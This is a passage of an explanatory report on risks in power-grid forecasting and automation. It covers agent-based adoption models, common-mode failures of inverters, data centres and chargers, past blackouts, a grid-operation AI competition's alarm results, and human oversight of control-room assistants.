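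Real records are longer but have the same weakness. Xu and Qadrdan fitted their three weights to British installations from 2021 to 2024, when fewer than 1% of homes had a heat pump. They considered this too little data, so they also matched the long-term trend to Sweden's from 1993 to 2022. This assumes that British households will eventually behave like Swedish ones, despite different homes and energy prices.

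Modellers argue that a good model can at least reproduce known years. *Modelling Solar PV Adoption in Irish Dairy Farms using Agent-Based Modelling* (2024) compared its simulation with data from 2005 to 2022 and came within 0.45% of the actual number of farms with solar panels in 2022. Such checks rule out many bad models, but a correct total can hide errors about individual farms that cancel out, and a match is weaker evidence if the modellers tuned the model to the same years.

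*Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a review of the field, found that even one of the more careful early studies had not checked its model against individual decisions. Rai and Robinson's 2015 model of household solar panels passed checks over time, by area and by type of household, but these all concerned groups. Another study in the review had no rigorous validation.

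Network planners need accurate results for small areas, where these models are weakest. Ganal and colleagues state that AgentHomeID's results become more dependable over larger areas, because the program estimates many details of each building, such as the age of its boiler. They also have no separate data to test the model against, because they used the available statistics to build it. They suggest running the simulation many times and reporting the probability of each outcome. They have not yet done this for individual buildings in real planning. For a planner, a 30% chance of 12 or more cars on a street might justify a cheap monitor but not a new transformer.

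Another common response to the validation problem is sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see how far the forecast moves. It identifies the assumptions that matter, but AgentHomeID's developers have so far changed only one input at a time. This can miss combined effects, such as when a small price cut persuades a few households and their neighbours then copy them. Repeated runs with the same inputs are even less informative. Xu and Qadrdan's 30 runs had a standard deviation of only 12 households around an average of 1,141, while changing the grant moved the forecast by hundreds.

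Published code would let other researchers replace a doubtful rule and rerun the model, and it would settle ambiguities. Xu and Qadrdan describe their affordability limit in two ways. In one, the yearly share of the cost can be at most half a household's income, which would exclude only incomes below £1,000 in the example above. In the other, the limit applies to the whole upfront cost, which would exclude incomes below £20,000, or below £35,000 without the grant. The second version could account for much of the grant's apparent effect. Fraunhofer is preparing AgentHomeID's code for release, but a contract prevents it from publishing the survey values behind owners' decisions. *Neighborhood model*, a Dutch model that uses data from the network company Enexis, has public documentation.

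The most convincing test of a model is whether it can forecast data that weren't used to build it. *Hierarchical Probabilistic Conformal Prediction for Distributed Energy Resources Adoption* (2024) ran this test for solar panels in Indianapolis, both citywide and by substation. Its monthly forecasts were close to the later records, and the true values fell within its forecast ranges at least as often as the stated probability. It used a statistical model without simulated households, which makes it a useful benchmark for agent-based models. If an agent-based model can't match its accuracy over the same months, there is little reason to trust that model over 20 years. The statistical model would probably be less accurate after a new grant or a ban on gas boilers, because the past data don't include such changes.

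### Language models as simulated households

Surveys are slow and expensive, and people sometimes give the answer they think they should. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) therefore tests whether language models can stand in for people in surveys about heating choices. A modeller could give a language model a description of a household's income, home and boiler, ask which heating system the household would choose, and repeat this for thousands of households.

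The large number of answers is misleading, however, because the simulated households can all share the same error. If a language model overestimates people's enthusiasm for heat pumps, simulating more households won't correct the error, whereas the mistakes of a thousand real respondents are largely separate and partly cancel out. The model may also have learned from the same socially acceptable answers that distort surveys.

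Testing an agent-based model against past years is also less informative when a language model simulates the households' decisions. Its training text may include reports on how many homes bought solar panels in those years, so it could reproduce the total without representing how people decide. Only data from after the language model's training avoid this problem.

A more cautious design prevents the language model from changing the central rule. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) starts from a model of Irish-style support for solar panels on dairy farms, in which the chance of buying is 1/(1 + exp(−(αU + β))), where U is the financial benefit. The researchers hold α and β at values fitted to data and allow the language model only to add to the result. This limits the damage from a bad answer and makes it easy to compare forecasts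 with and without the addition. For now, language models seem better suited to suggesting behaviour worth testing than to replacing surveys.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Suppose the planner for the street with 8 cars relied on the payback rule and left the 200-kilowatt transformer in place, and two years later the street has 16 cars. The transformer can still carry the load. The homes already use 120 kilowatts on a winter evening, and at the Flemish rate the 16 cars add only about 32 kilowatts, which brings the peak to about 152 kilowatts.

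Five years later, an electricity supplier introduces a cheap rate from 9 p.m., and the owners set their chargers to start then. On a cold night the load reaches 232 kilowatts, 16% above the transformer's rating. The transformer probably survives, but heat ages its insulation. According to the Danish study, this can happen while voltage is still within its limits, so customers may notice nothing, and the company won't either unless the transformer has a monitor. After several such winters the transformer fails, most likely on a very cold evening, and the street has no power until a crew replaces it.

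Fixing one failed transformer is routine, but the planner used the same rule for every street, so other transformers are likely to reach their limits in the same few years. Rapson and Shaffer quote a 2024 estimate from a US national laboratory that utilities were waiting up to two years for new transformers, at prices 400% to 900% higher than three years before. They also cite a study of 5,000 real Californian feeders, which estimated that two-thirds of the state's circuits will need upgrades by 2045. A company that discovers the error late therefore faces a long wait. Reinforcing every street in advance would avoid this, but customers would pay for many transformers they never needed.

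Managed charging uses software to stagger when electric cars start charging, which can delay a utility's grid upgrades. PNNL, the laboratory behind the Olympic Peninsula experiment, estimated that it could postpone upgrades on one Californian feeder by 5 to 15 years. Managed charging works only if enough owners join, but Rapson and Shaffer report early evidence that many don't.

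## Failures that reach many automated devices at once

Many devices can fail at once from one shared cause, which engineers call common-mode failure. Automated devices can repeat a shared mistake within seconds, whereas a planner who applies one faulty forecasting rule to every street can overload many transformers within a few years.

Suppose 1,000 batteries can each deliver 1 megawatt, and each is out of service on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about 10 megawatts are missing on a typical day, and the chance of losing more than 30 is less than one in a million. If every failure has the same cause, nothing is missing on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 megawatts are missing on the other day. Each battery is equally reliable in both cases, so testing one battery can't reveal the difference. Even if only a tenth of each battery's failures came from the shared cause, the whole fleet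 would fail together about once every three years.

Transmission operators prepare for the loss of any single large element, such as a power station. They prepare for a thousand small devices failing at once only if someone has noticed what the devices have in common. AI played little part in the best-documented cases of such failures, but they show how these failures happen.

### One shutdown rule in German solar systems

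Until 2011, solar systems in Germany shut down automatically when grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was a sensible response to excess supply for a single system, but all the systems would reach the threshold at the same time. The threshold was well within the 0.8 hertz by which Europe's grid frequency may briefly deviate after a large loss.

*Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys that found about 9 gigawatts of capacity could shut down abruptly in sunny conditions. European reserves could cover a loss of up to 3 gigawatts. The trade publication NS Energy puts the capacity at risk higher, at more than four times the reserve. It adds that frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006.

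Suppose 2 gigawatts of excess supply push frequency up to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. If 9 gigawatts of solar power shut down at that frequency, the excess becomes a shortage of 7 gigawatts. If the shutdown thresholds are instead spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.1 hertz, each rise of 0.1 hertz turns off 1 gigawatt. The excess then disappears by the time frequency reaches 50.4 hertz, even without help from other reserves, and most of the solar systems keep running.

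Inverters installed since 2012 reduce their output gradually as frequency rises, according to pv Europe. Refitting older ones was slow. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, estimated that refitting solar systems would cost €65 million to €175 million, excluding some administrative costs. The government ordered the refit in 2012 but exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less.

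About 90,000 systems of 30 to 100 kilowatts were due for an upgrade by May 2014. That August, pv magazine (2014) reported that the work had fallen behind because network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Removing a simple faulty rule therefore took more than two years.

The problem involved only a fixed threshold, not AI. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction, which replaced the threshold, has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to stabilise frequency on some occasions.

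### Data centres that switch to backup power together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Protection relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. The line's automatic controls then tried several times to put it back into service, as designed, because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, counts six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

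About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid when the data centres' own protective equipment switched the sites to backup power, which is meant to keep computers running through a disturbance. No utility equipment had disconnected the load.

Many battery systems return a site to the grid as soon as voltage recovers. But some sites count voltage dips and, after three within about a minute, stay on backup power until a person reconnects them. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. Both the line controls and the dip counters worked as designed, but nobody had designed them to work together.

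The sudden loss of demand raised frequency to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 1.07 per unit, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring voltage down. NERC found no serious risk to the grid that evening but warned that larger losses could follow.

A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts occurred in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Load in the area run by PJM, the regional grid operator, fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. By the German ministry's measure, this equals the output of roughly four or five large power stations.

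*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) and accompanying slides from the local utility, Dominion, describe two waves of disconnections. The first, of 2,970 megawatts, raised voltage enough to make other data centres disconnect about a minute later, which removed another 1,099 megawatts. Together these slightly exceed the net fall in load. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators brought the area's control error back within its limit in nine minutes, when 30 were allowed, and the customers reconnected within half an hour. Dominion calls its findings preliminary.

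Many of these sites may have been running AI, but ordinary protective equipment took them off the grid. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs electrical systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, blames the industry's practice of repeating the same designs from one campus to the next. He argues that no individual setting was wrong. Every owner had good reason to choose a sensitive setting, because moving to batteries costs a site almost nothing, while a computer failure can be very expensive.

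### What NERC has found and required

After an initial alert in September 2025, NERC asked grid companies how they handled large computing loads. It assessed 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load, and models could not predict how 25,504 megawatts of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. Without those predictions, operators can't prepare for the loss of that load.

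In May 2026 NERC issued *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert at its highest level. It asks planners to collect data centres' protection settings, test new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal, and install fault recorders. It also asks them to plan for the loss of several computing sites at once, wherever one fault could plausibly cause it. Companies had to report their progress by August, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions.

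Binding rules are on the way. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) six days before the July 2026 event. The order required NERC to file its first standards by 31 December. The drafts cover connection studies, modelling data, communication with operators, and coordination of protective equipment. They passed their final ballot in October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

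These first standards leave out the most direct remedy, a minimum voltage and frequency disturbance that a site must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement in 2027. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts also apply only to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's earlier draft threshold was 20 megawatts. Under the new threshold, the standards would not cover a hundred sites of 40 megawatts each, which could disconnect together and remove 4,000 megawatts of demand.

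### Car chargers that start on the hour

A cheap night-time tariff can synchronise devices that have no connection to each other, like the 36 cars on the simulated Danish feeder. This can happen without any AI if the devices have timers and accurate clocks. Across a country, 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each would add 700 megawatts of demand when the cheap period began.

Great Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require home and workplace chargers to come with pre-set charging hours outside the evening peak. They also require a random delay, without which the pre-set hours would encourage many chargers to start together. The delay is up to ten minutes by default, and chargers must allow this maximum to be raised to as much as 30 minutes.

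The table shows the average rate at which demand would rise.

| Starts spread over | 100,000 chargers (MW per second) | 1 million chargers (MW per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 70 | 700 |
| 10 minutes | 1.2 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 0.4 | 3.9 |

If 100,000 chargers each wait a random time of up to ten minutes, about 1,670 start in any ten seconds and add 12 megawatts of demand. With so many devices, the actual number stays close to this average. The delay gives slower controls time to bring up generation as demand rises, whereas fast reserves would otherwise have to cover all 700 megawatts at once. But a fleet ten times larger would add 117 megawatts every ten seconds, so regulators may need to lengthen the delay as more people buy electric cars.

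The random delay makes demand rise more slowly but does not lower its peak. On the street with 16 electric cars, the chargers start about 38 seconds apart on average, and after ten minutes all 16 can be drawing a total of 112 kilowatts. The delay therefore gives an overloaded transformer almost no relief. Reducing the load requires managed charging, in which some cars wait until others have finished.

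### One supplier behind many devices

Many inverters and chargers connect to their manufacturer's cloud service, which owners use to check output and the manufacturer uses to send software updates. A failure or intrusion in that service could affect equipment in thousands of homes served by many different network companies. Those companies might not know how much capacity depends on the service.

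In March 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud services of three manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Forescout warned that an attacker who controlled enough of the inverters could disturb the grid. The manufacturers fixed the reported problems. The disclosure did not show that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against a grid, and the vulnerabilities did not depend on AI.

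If each home inverter produces 5 kilowatts, a failure would have to reach 600,000 of them to match the 3 gigawatts that European reserves can cover. An attacker can choose a sunny day when reserves are already low, whereas an accidental failure comes at a random time. The supplier may also be a concern. Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's information security office has warned that the country's energy supply could be open to Chinese interference, because China makes many of the inverters.

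On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that the distribution companies lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating and the heat supply continued. No AI was running the sites, but CERT Polska suspected that the attackers had used a language model to write part of their destructive code.

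The farms were separate plants, but many had similar equipment with similar gaps in basic security, so the attackers could repeat at one site what had worked at another. The loss of communication also meant that operators could not have adjusted those farms remotely if frequency or voltage had moved outside its limits that day.

### What copies of an AI controller would share

German engineers could find the 50.2-hertz problem by reading a rule and adding up the capacity that followed it. This method wouldn't work for a learned controller, which has no such rule to read. Every copy of the controller could have the same hidden threshold, at which some unusual combination of voltage, price and sunshine makes its output change sharply.

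Copies of the same controller on different streets normally behave differently because they receive different readings, which provides some protection. This protection is lost when all the copies share an input. Suppose 300,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each run the same learned controller, and a fault in the price feed makes them all switch from full charging to full discharging. Each battery changes by 10 kilowatts, so the total swing is 3,000 megawatts. Grid frequency, regional weather and missing data that software replaces with zeros could also synchronise the batteries.

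Training each copy separately would help only partly. The copies would differ in detail, but if they all trained in a simulator that overstated the effect of reactive power, they would all absorb too little of it on a sunny afternoon. They might also share the software that cleans their inputs, and a faulty update to it could reach them all on the same night.

Mistakes from a language model used at many utilities would spread more slowly, because engineers usually read its answers before acting. Suppose forty utilities ask the same model how to time the automatic attempts to restore a line near data centres, and every answer fails to account for the dip counters. The forty settings would look like independent decisions, and an engineer who compared one with a neighbouring utility's would find that they agreed. An outage at the model's supplier could also leave all forty utilities without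 the tool during the same storm.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. No published investigation appears to attribute a grid disturbance to copies of one learned controller, but few such controllers run real equipment, so the absence of accidents is only weak evidence of safety. RAND's simulation of AI adoption represented AI too simply to resolve the question. The Australian battery study is better evidence that shared software can make separately owned equipment behave alike, although it concerned bids and prices, not power cuts. Stronger evidence comes from the inverters and data centres, where much simpler devices had the same problem.

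### How well the remedies work

Random delay is cheap, needs no communication, and suits any task that can wait ten minutes. It doesn't suit emergency response, because a battery that waits several minutes to support falling frequency is useless. For fast responses, engineers can randomise the threshold that triggers each device instead of the delay. Neither method protects against an attacker who can change the device's software.

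Diverse settings limit how much equipment reacts at the same point. If Germany had divided its 9 gigawatts equally among three thresholds, each step would have removed 3 gigawatts, the entire European reserve. More steps would have been safer, and a gradual response is safer still. Diversity makes the fleet harder to model, since planners need to know every setting and its share of capacity. Buying from three brands may provide less diversity than it seems to if all three use the same component or cloud provider.

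Ride-through requirements address the data-centre problem most directly, by making equipment stay connected during brief disturbances. They were applied earlier to wind and solar farms, which once disconnected too easily for similar reasons. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019, and mandatory standards came later. Texas has had a requirement for data centres since August 2026, according to Savalia, and PJM filed its own proposal for them in November.

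The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argues that new rules should reflect the equipment's technical limits and not single out one industry. The first point has some merit, since Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot ride through such disturbances. He still favours coordination, and would remove the dip counters that keep a data center campus off the grid for hours.

Existing sites are harder to deal with than new ones. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) sets separate transition rules for projects under way before 1 November 2026, and applies the full requirements to an older site when its owner makes a major change. The data centres that disconnected in July may therefore keep their present settings for years. When Germany faced the same choice, it paid to refit existing equipment.

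Limiting how much capacity one command can switch would extend the N-1 rule to suppliers. If reserves can cover 3 gigawatts, no single cloud account, update or controller should be able to switch more than that at once, and the limit should preferably be much lower. A manufacturer with 10 gigawatts of inverters could comply by dividing them into at least four groups with separate credentials and updating one group at a time. Of the four remedies, only this one restricts what an intruder can do, provided the groups are kept separate.

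A limit would be hard to apply in practice because regulators usually record who owns a power station, not whose software controls it. Even the Australian study could identify the supplier for only some of the batteries. A limit would therefore first require a register of who can send commands to which equipment. The limit would also have to cover small devices, because 600,000 home inverters can matter as much as three large power stations.

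## How human operators supervise automated decisions

Dividing devices into groups limits how much damage one bad command can do. Many companies also rely on a person who can reject a bad command before it takes effect. The protection this person provides depends on what the program may do by itself and how fast the grid is changing.

### Four degrees of authority

Suppose a transmission line is carrying 108% of its rated load, and opening a switch at a substation would move some of the power to other lines. A program could have any of four degrees of authority over the switch:

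- It informs: the program reports the overload, and an operator looks for a remedy.
- It recommends: the program proposes opening the switch and waits for the operator to approve.
- It acts unless stopped: the program announces that it will open the switch in five minutes, and the operator can cancel.
- It acts alone: the program opens the switch and reports afterwards.

An agent can recommend an action and wait for the operator's approval, or announce an action and carry it out unless the operator stops it. The difference matters most when the operator misses the message. After a missed recommendation, the agent does nothing and an overloaded line stays overloaded, while an announced action goes ahead even if it is wrong. Acting unless stopped therefore suits cases where delay does more harm than a mistake, such as starting a transformer's cooling fans. A recommendation is better for cutting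 off customers.

| Control layer | Time available | Authority that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Acts alone |
| Primary response | Up to 60 seconds | Acts alone |
| Secondary control | 1 to 10 minutes | Acts alone, while dispatchers watch and can take over |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Informs, recommends or acts unless stopped |
| Planning | Years | Informs or recommends |

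A person cannot approve the actions in the first two rows in time. Suppose a dispatcher needs 20 seconds to notice a message, check one screen and approve a response. If the loss of a power station makes frequency fall by 0.1 hertz a second, the deviation reaches the 0.8-hertz limit in European rules within 8 seconds.

A program can also make too many decisions for a person to approve each one. A program that sends new settings to 1,000 home batteries every five minutes makes 12,000 decisions an hour, while a person who spends two minutes on each can check 30 an hour. People have to do most of their supervision of such a program before it runs, by choosing its limits, testing it and deciding how much equipment it may control.

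Two large blackouts show what else supervision requires. AI caused neither of them.

### Ohio, 2003: an alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees. The control room's alarm was not working, so the operators did not know the lines were out and took no action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

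The alarm was part of a conventional energy-management program with about four million lines of code. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the fault as a software bug rather than the result of an attack. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that FirstEnergy did not periodically check whether the alarm program was running. Forty minutes after the program failed, the computer support staff still did not know, and nobody had told the operators.

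An alarm screen with no new messages looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has stopped. One remedy is to send a test message every minute and have a separate device sound an alarm if it doesn't arrive. An AI assistant that normally sends a recommendation only when it finds a problem creates the same ambiguity, so operators need another way to tell whether it has found nothing or stopped working.

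NERC blamed the people and organisations whose decisions had left the alarm and the trees in that condition, and did not treat either as a cause in itself. The joint US-Canadian investigation likewise criticised FirstEnergy's training and communications. A working alarm would have given the operators a chance to act but would not have ensured that they acted correctly.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a collapse faster than the switches

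The blackout of 28 April 2025 left operators very little time to act. In the half hour before it, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that this also raised voltage in Spain and Portugal, which moved the grid closer to its voltage limit.

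The main times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European transmission operators on the official investigation. The first and last times come from Power Magazine's account of the same investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
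| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The rise in voltage reinforced itself. Absorbing reactive power holds voltage down, but many wind and solar plants absorbed it only in a fixed proportion to the active power they produced. If a plant absorbs 0.2 megavars for each megawatt, for example, cutting its output by 500 megawatts removes 100 megavars of absorption. As voltage rose, protective equipment disconnected plants, and the loss of their absorption raised voltage further and caused more disconnections.

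Spain also had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Operators switched them by hand and had disconnected some when voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E concluded that the operators could not connect the rest in time. They had 22 seconds between the first large disconnection and the loss of step.

Europe's method for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was above 1.1 per unit for a shorter time, 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the investigators' report.

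As frequency fell that day, automatic relays cut off customers as designed. But the defence plans behind them were written for a shortage of generation and included no measures against high voltage. Cutting off customers can raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

The investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors, and generators that adjust reactive power in response to voltage, neither of which needs AI. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes their finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the two countries' grids synchronised, although some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia.

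### Learning to run a power network

Most research on AI for control rooms concerns slower decisions, such as relieving an overloaded line. The main experiments are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which entrants submit programs that operate a simulated transmission grid. The simulator, Grid2Op, calculates a new power flow after every action. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 competition, which attracted 100 participants. Several employees of RTE, the French transmission operator, co-wrote the paper.

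The network was about a third of a standard 118-bus test system. Each agent had to run it through 24 scenarios, each a week long and divided into five-minute steps. At every step, the agent could see the whole network and could:

- reconnect or disconnect a line
- rearrange the connections inside a substation, so that power takes a different path
- change how much the power stations produce, which costs more

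The agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. It could test an action in the simulator before using it, but it could not see future demand, sunshine or failures. It could rearrange only one substation per step and had to wait before changing the same equipment again. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines. The scenario ended if any customer lost power.

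About once a day, a second program, the opponent, disconnected a line for two to eight hours. It chose the line at random from a set of ten, with heavily loaded lines more likely to be chosen. This tested whether agents could cope with a failure while already managing a difficult network.

The two best agents each kept the power on for the full week in 16 of the 24 scenarios, and both failed in seven of the same scenarios. Both started from a set of useful actions learned by the winner of a 2020 competition.

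The winning agent, xd_silly, used a neural network to predict how each action would change the spare capacity on every line. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and tested the most promising ones in the simulator. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, used hand-written rules and simulation to choose the best immediate action. Like the winner, most of the better language-model agents combine learning with conventional calculation.

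A survival rate of two-thirds would be unacceptable on a real grid, where a transmission operator expects to go years without such a failure. But the opponent made these weeks unusually hard, and no person could step in.

### Warning the operator before a failure

Marot and colleagues did not expect grid companies to let such agents run without an operator any time soon, so they asked whether an agent could warn the operator when its actions were unlikely to work. To raise an alarm, the agent had to name one of three areas of the network.

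People can't respond to constant alarms, so each agent had an attention budget. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours to raise another.

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a failure, which would give an operator time to study the problem. Alarms in the last 10 minutes were too late to count, and those more than an hour ahead were too vague. The published formula for the score was

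100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25)

multiplied by 0.67 if the agent named the wrong area. An alarm 45 minutes ahead would therefore earn 60 points with the right area and 40 with the wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and completing the scenario earned 100. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the network 70%.

| Agent | Operation | Alarms | Total |
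|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 59.80 | 51.94 | 57.45 |
| SupremaciaChina | 54.69 | 31.17 | 47.63 |
| maze-rl | 54.18 | 29.61 | 46.81 |
| IndigoSix | 45.57 | 6.17 | 33.75 |
| lujixiang | 42.21 | −5.50 | 27.90 |

An agent that survives gets full marks on the alarm score without giving a warning, so the score only partly measures how well an agent recognised its limits. The failures are more informative. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 failures and the runner-up before 4 of its 8, all 15 to 45 minutes ahead.

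In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, an alarm came only 10 minutes before the end. These failures often followed the sudden loss of an important high-voltage line. The agents could respond to an overload that built up gradually, but usually did not warn that the network was one failure away from collapse.

They were also poor at locating the problem. The scores for individual failures match a formula that squares the timing error, not the published formula. If that formula was used, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, which is no better than choosing among three areas at random. An operator with half an hour to prevent a blackout could have spent much of that time looking in the wrong area.

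The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 over the roughly 132 days it kept the network running. Most did not precede a failure, though some may have marked real danger that the agent later escaped. An operator would have had to investigate them all without knowing which mattered.

The alarm budget also affected timing and made some agents look better than they were. In two failures, Marot and colleagues suspect that the agents' last alarms were well timed partly because they had no points left for a later one. In another scenario, the runner-up spent its last point on an alarm 75 minutes before failing, which was too early to count. The winner survived that moment but failed near the end of the same week, with a valid alarm.

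### Better agents can be harder to supervise

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios. The first raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if that would cause a severe overload. They tried each rule with two agents, one that took no action and one that searched for remedies by simulation.

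| Agent | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for remedies | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

*Scenarios in which the alarm was valid. Neither agent completed any scenario.*

Improving an agent can make its failures rarer but the remaining ones harder to predict. When an agent does nothing, an overload usually leads to failure, so a simple alarm rule based on overloads can predict failures. An agent that searches for remedies fixes the simple overloads, and its remaining failures have more complicated causes. The same rule then wastes its limited number of alarms on problems the agent can solve.

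The agents in these results date from 2021, which is old for AI, and newer ones may judge their limits better. Grid benchmarks published in 2026 have mostly tested language models on engineering studies, and their main scores count correct answers rather than useful warnings. For example, GPT-5.5's list of the worst pairs of line failures left out most of those pairs, so it needed a warning that it was incomplete.

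The competition also had no human operators. The attention budget was a formula, and raising an alarm did nothing to prevent the failure. The results therefore can't show whether 35 minutes is enough, or whether operators would still take an alarm seriously after ten false ones. Trials with control-room staff are a better way to answer those questions, and the simulated control room that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon plan to use would be a suitable place to run them.

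### Over-reliance and loss of practice

Reliable automation can make its supervisors less effective. Marot and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators stop following the grid closely because the automation handles it. When they suddenly have to intervene, they don't know what the problem is or where it started.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983), a classic paper on industrial control, argues that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases its designers could not automate. Those cases demand the most skill, but operators have less routine work to practise on.

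Operators get much less practice when an assistant resolves most overloads. Suppose a control room has 200 overloads a year, split evenly among five teams, so each team handles 40. If an assistant resolves 95% of them, each team handles two a year, and those two are likely to be unusually difficult.

The 2003 blackout is evidence that real grid operators can rely too much on automation, though in this case it was an alarm and not an AI assistant. FirstEnergy's staff depended on the alarm to learn of lost lines, and when it stopped working they did not discover the losses in time by other means. Poor training and communications also contributed, and one case can't show how common over-reliance is.

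Operators can also start approving recommendations out of habit. Suppose an assistant makes 50 recommendations a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the operator catches half of the errors. On average, one wrong action goes ahead every two days. An operator who rarely sees a bad recommendation may gradually check less carefully, so the share of errors caught could fall as the assistant improves.

A company can measure how well operators catch the assistant's mistakes by planting some in a training simulator and counting how many the operators reject. It can also have operators work some shifts without the assistant, or write down their own remedy before seeing the assistant's. These exercises take time that the assistant was supposed to save.

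Investigators of the Iberian blackout recommended regular joint drills on the grid's emergency defences, and joint training in restoring power at least every three years. A control room that uses an AI assistant every day would probably need to practise working without it much more often.

### Whether the person can intervene

People often defend automation in control rooms by pointing out that a person remains "in the loop", and this does provide some protection. Experienced operators know things that are missing from the data, such as an unreliable switch or a repair crew working near a line, and they may notice when a recommendation makes no sense. But they can prevent a mistake only if they have enough time and information, the authority to intervene, and an alternative course of action.

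Operators need enough time to understand a problem and for a new action to take effect. *The Iberian blackout*, by Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos, reports that the Spanish operator ordered more conventional power stations to start at about 12:26 on the day of the blackout. The order was sensible, but the grid collapsed seven minutes later and the stations needed about an hour and a half to start, so the order would have had to come that morning to help.

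pv magazine reported that the Spanish operators also lacked a live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. They could see voltage, but not how much protection remained against a further rise. An assistant that displays only its recommendation creates a similar problem, because the operator also needs to see the predicted result, the age of the measurements and which values the software has estimated.

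An operator may hesitate to reject a recommendation if the company demands a written reason for refusing but not for accepting. An operator who rejects good advice and causes a power cut may also face more criticism than one who follows bad advice. A company that wants independent judgement has to protect operators who make reasonable decisions that turn out badly. Legal duties of human oversight can support this, but they don't give operators more time to assess a recommendation.

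An operator who rejects an automated assistant's advice needs another way to prevent a failure. In 2003, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That would have cut off many customers to protect millions of others. Such an option should work without the assistant, because the assistant itself may have failed.

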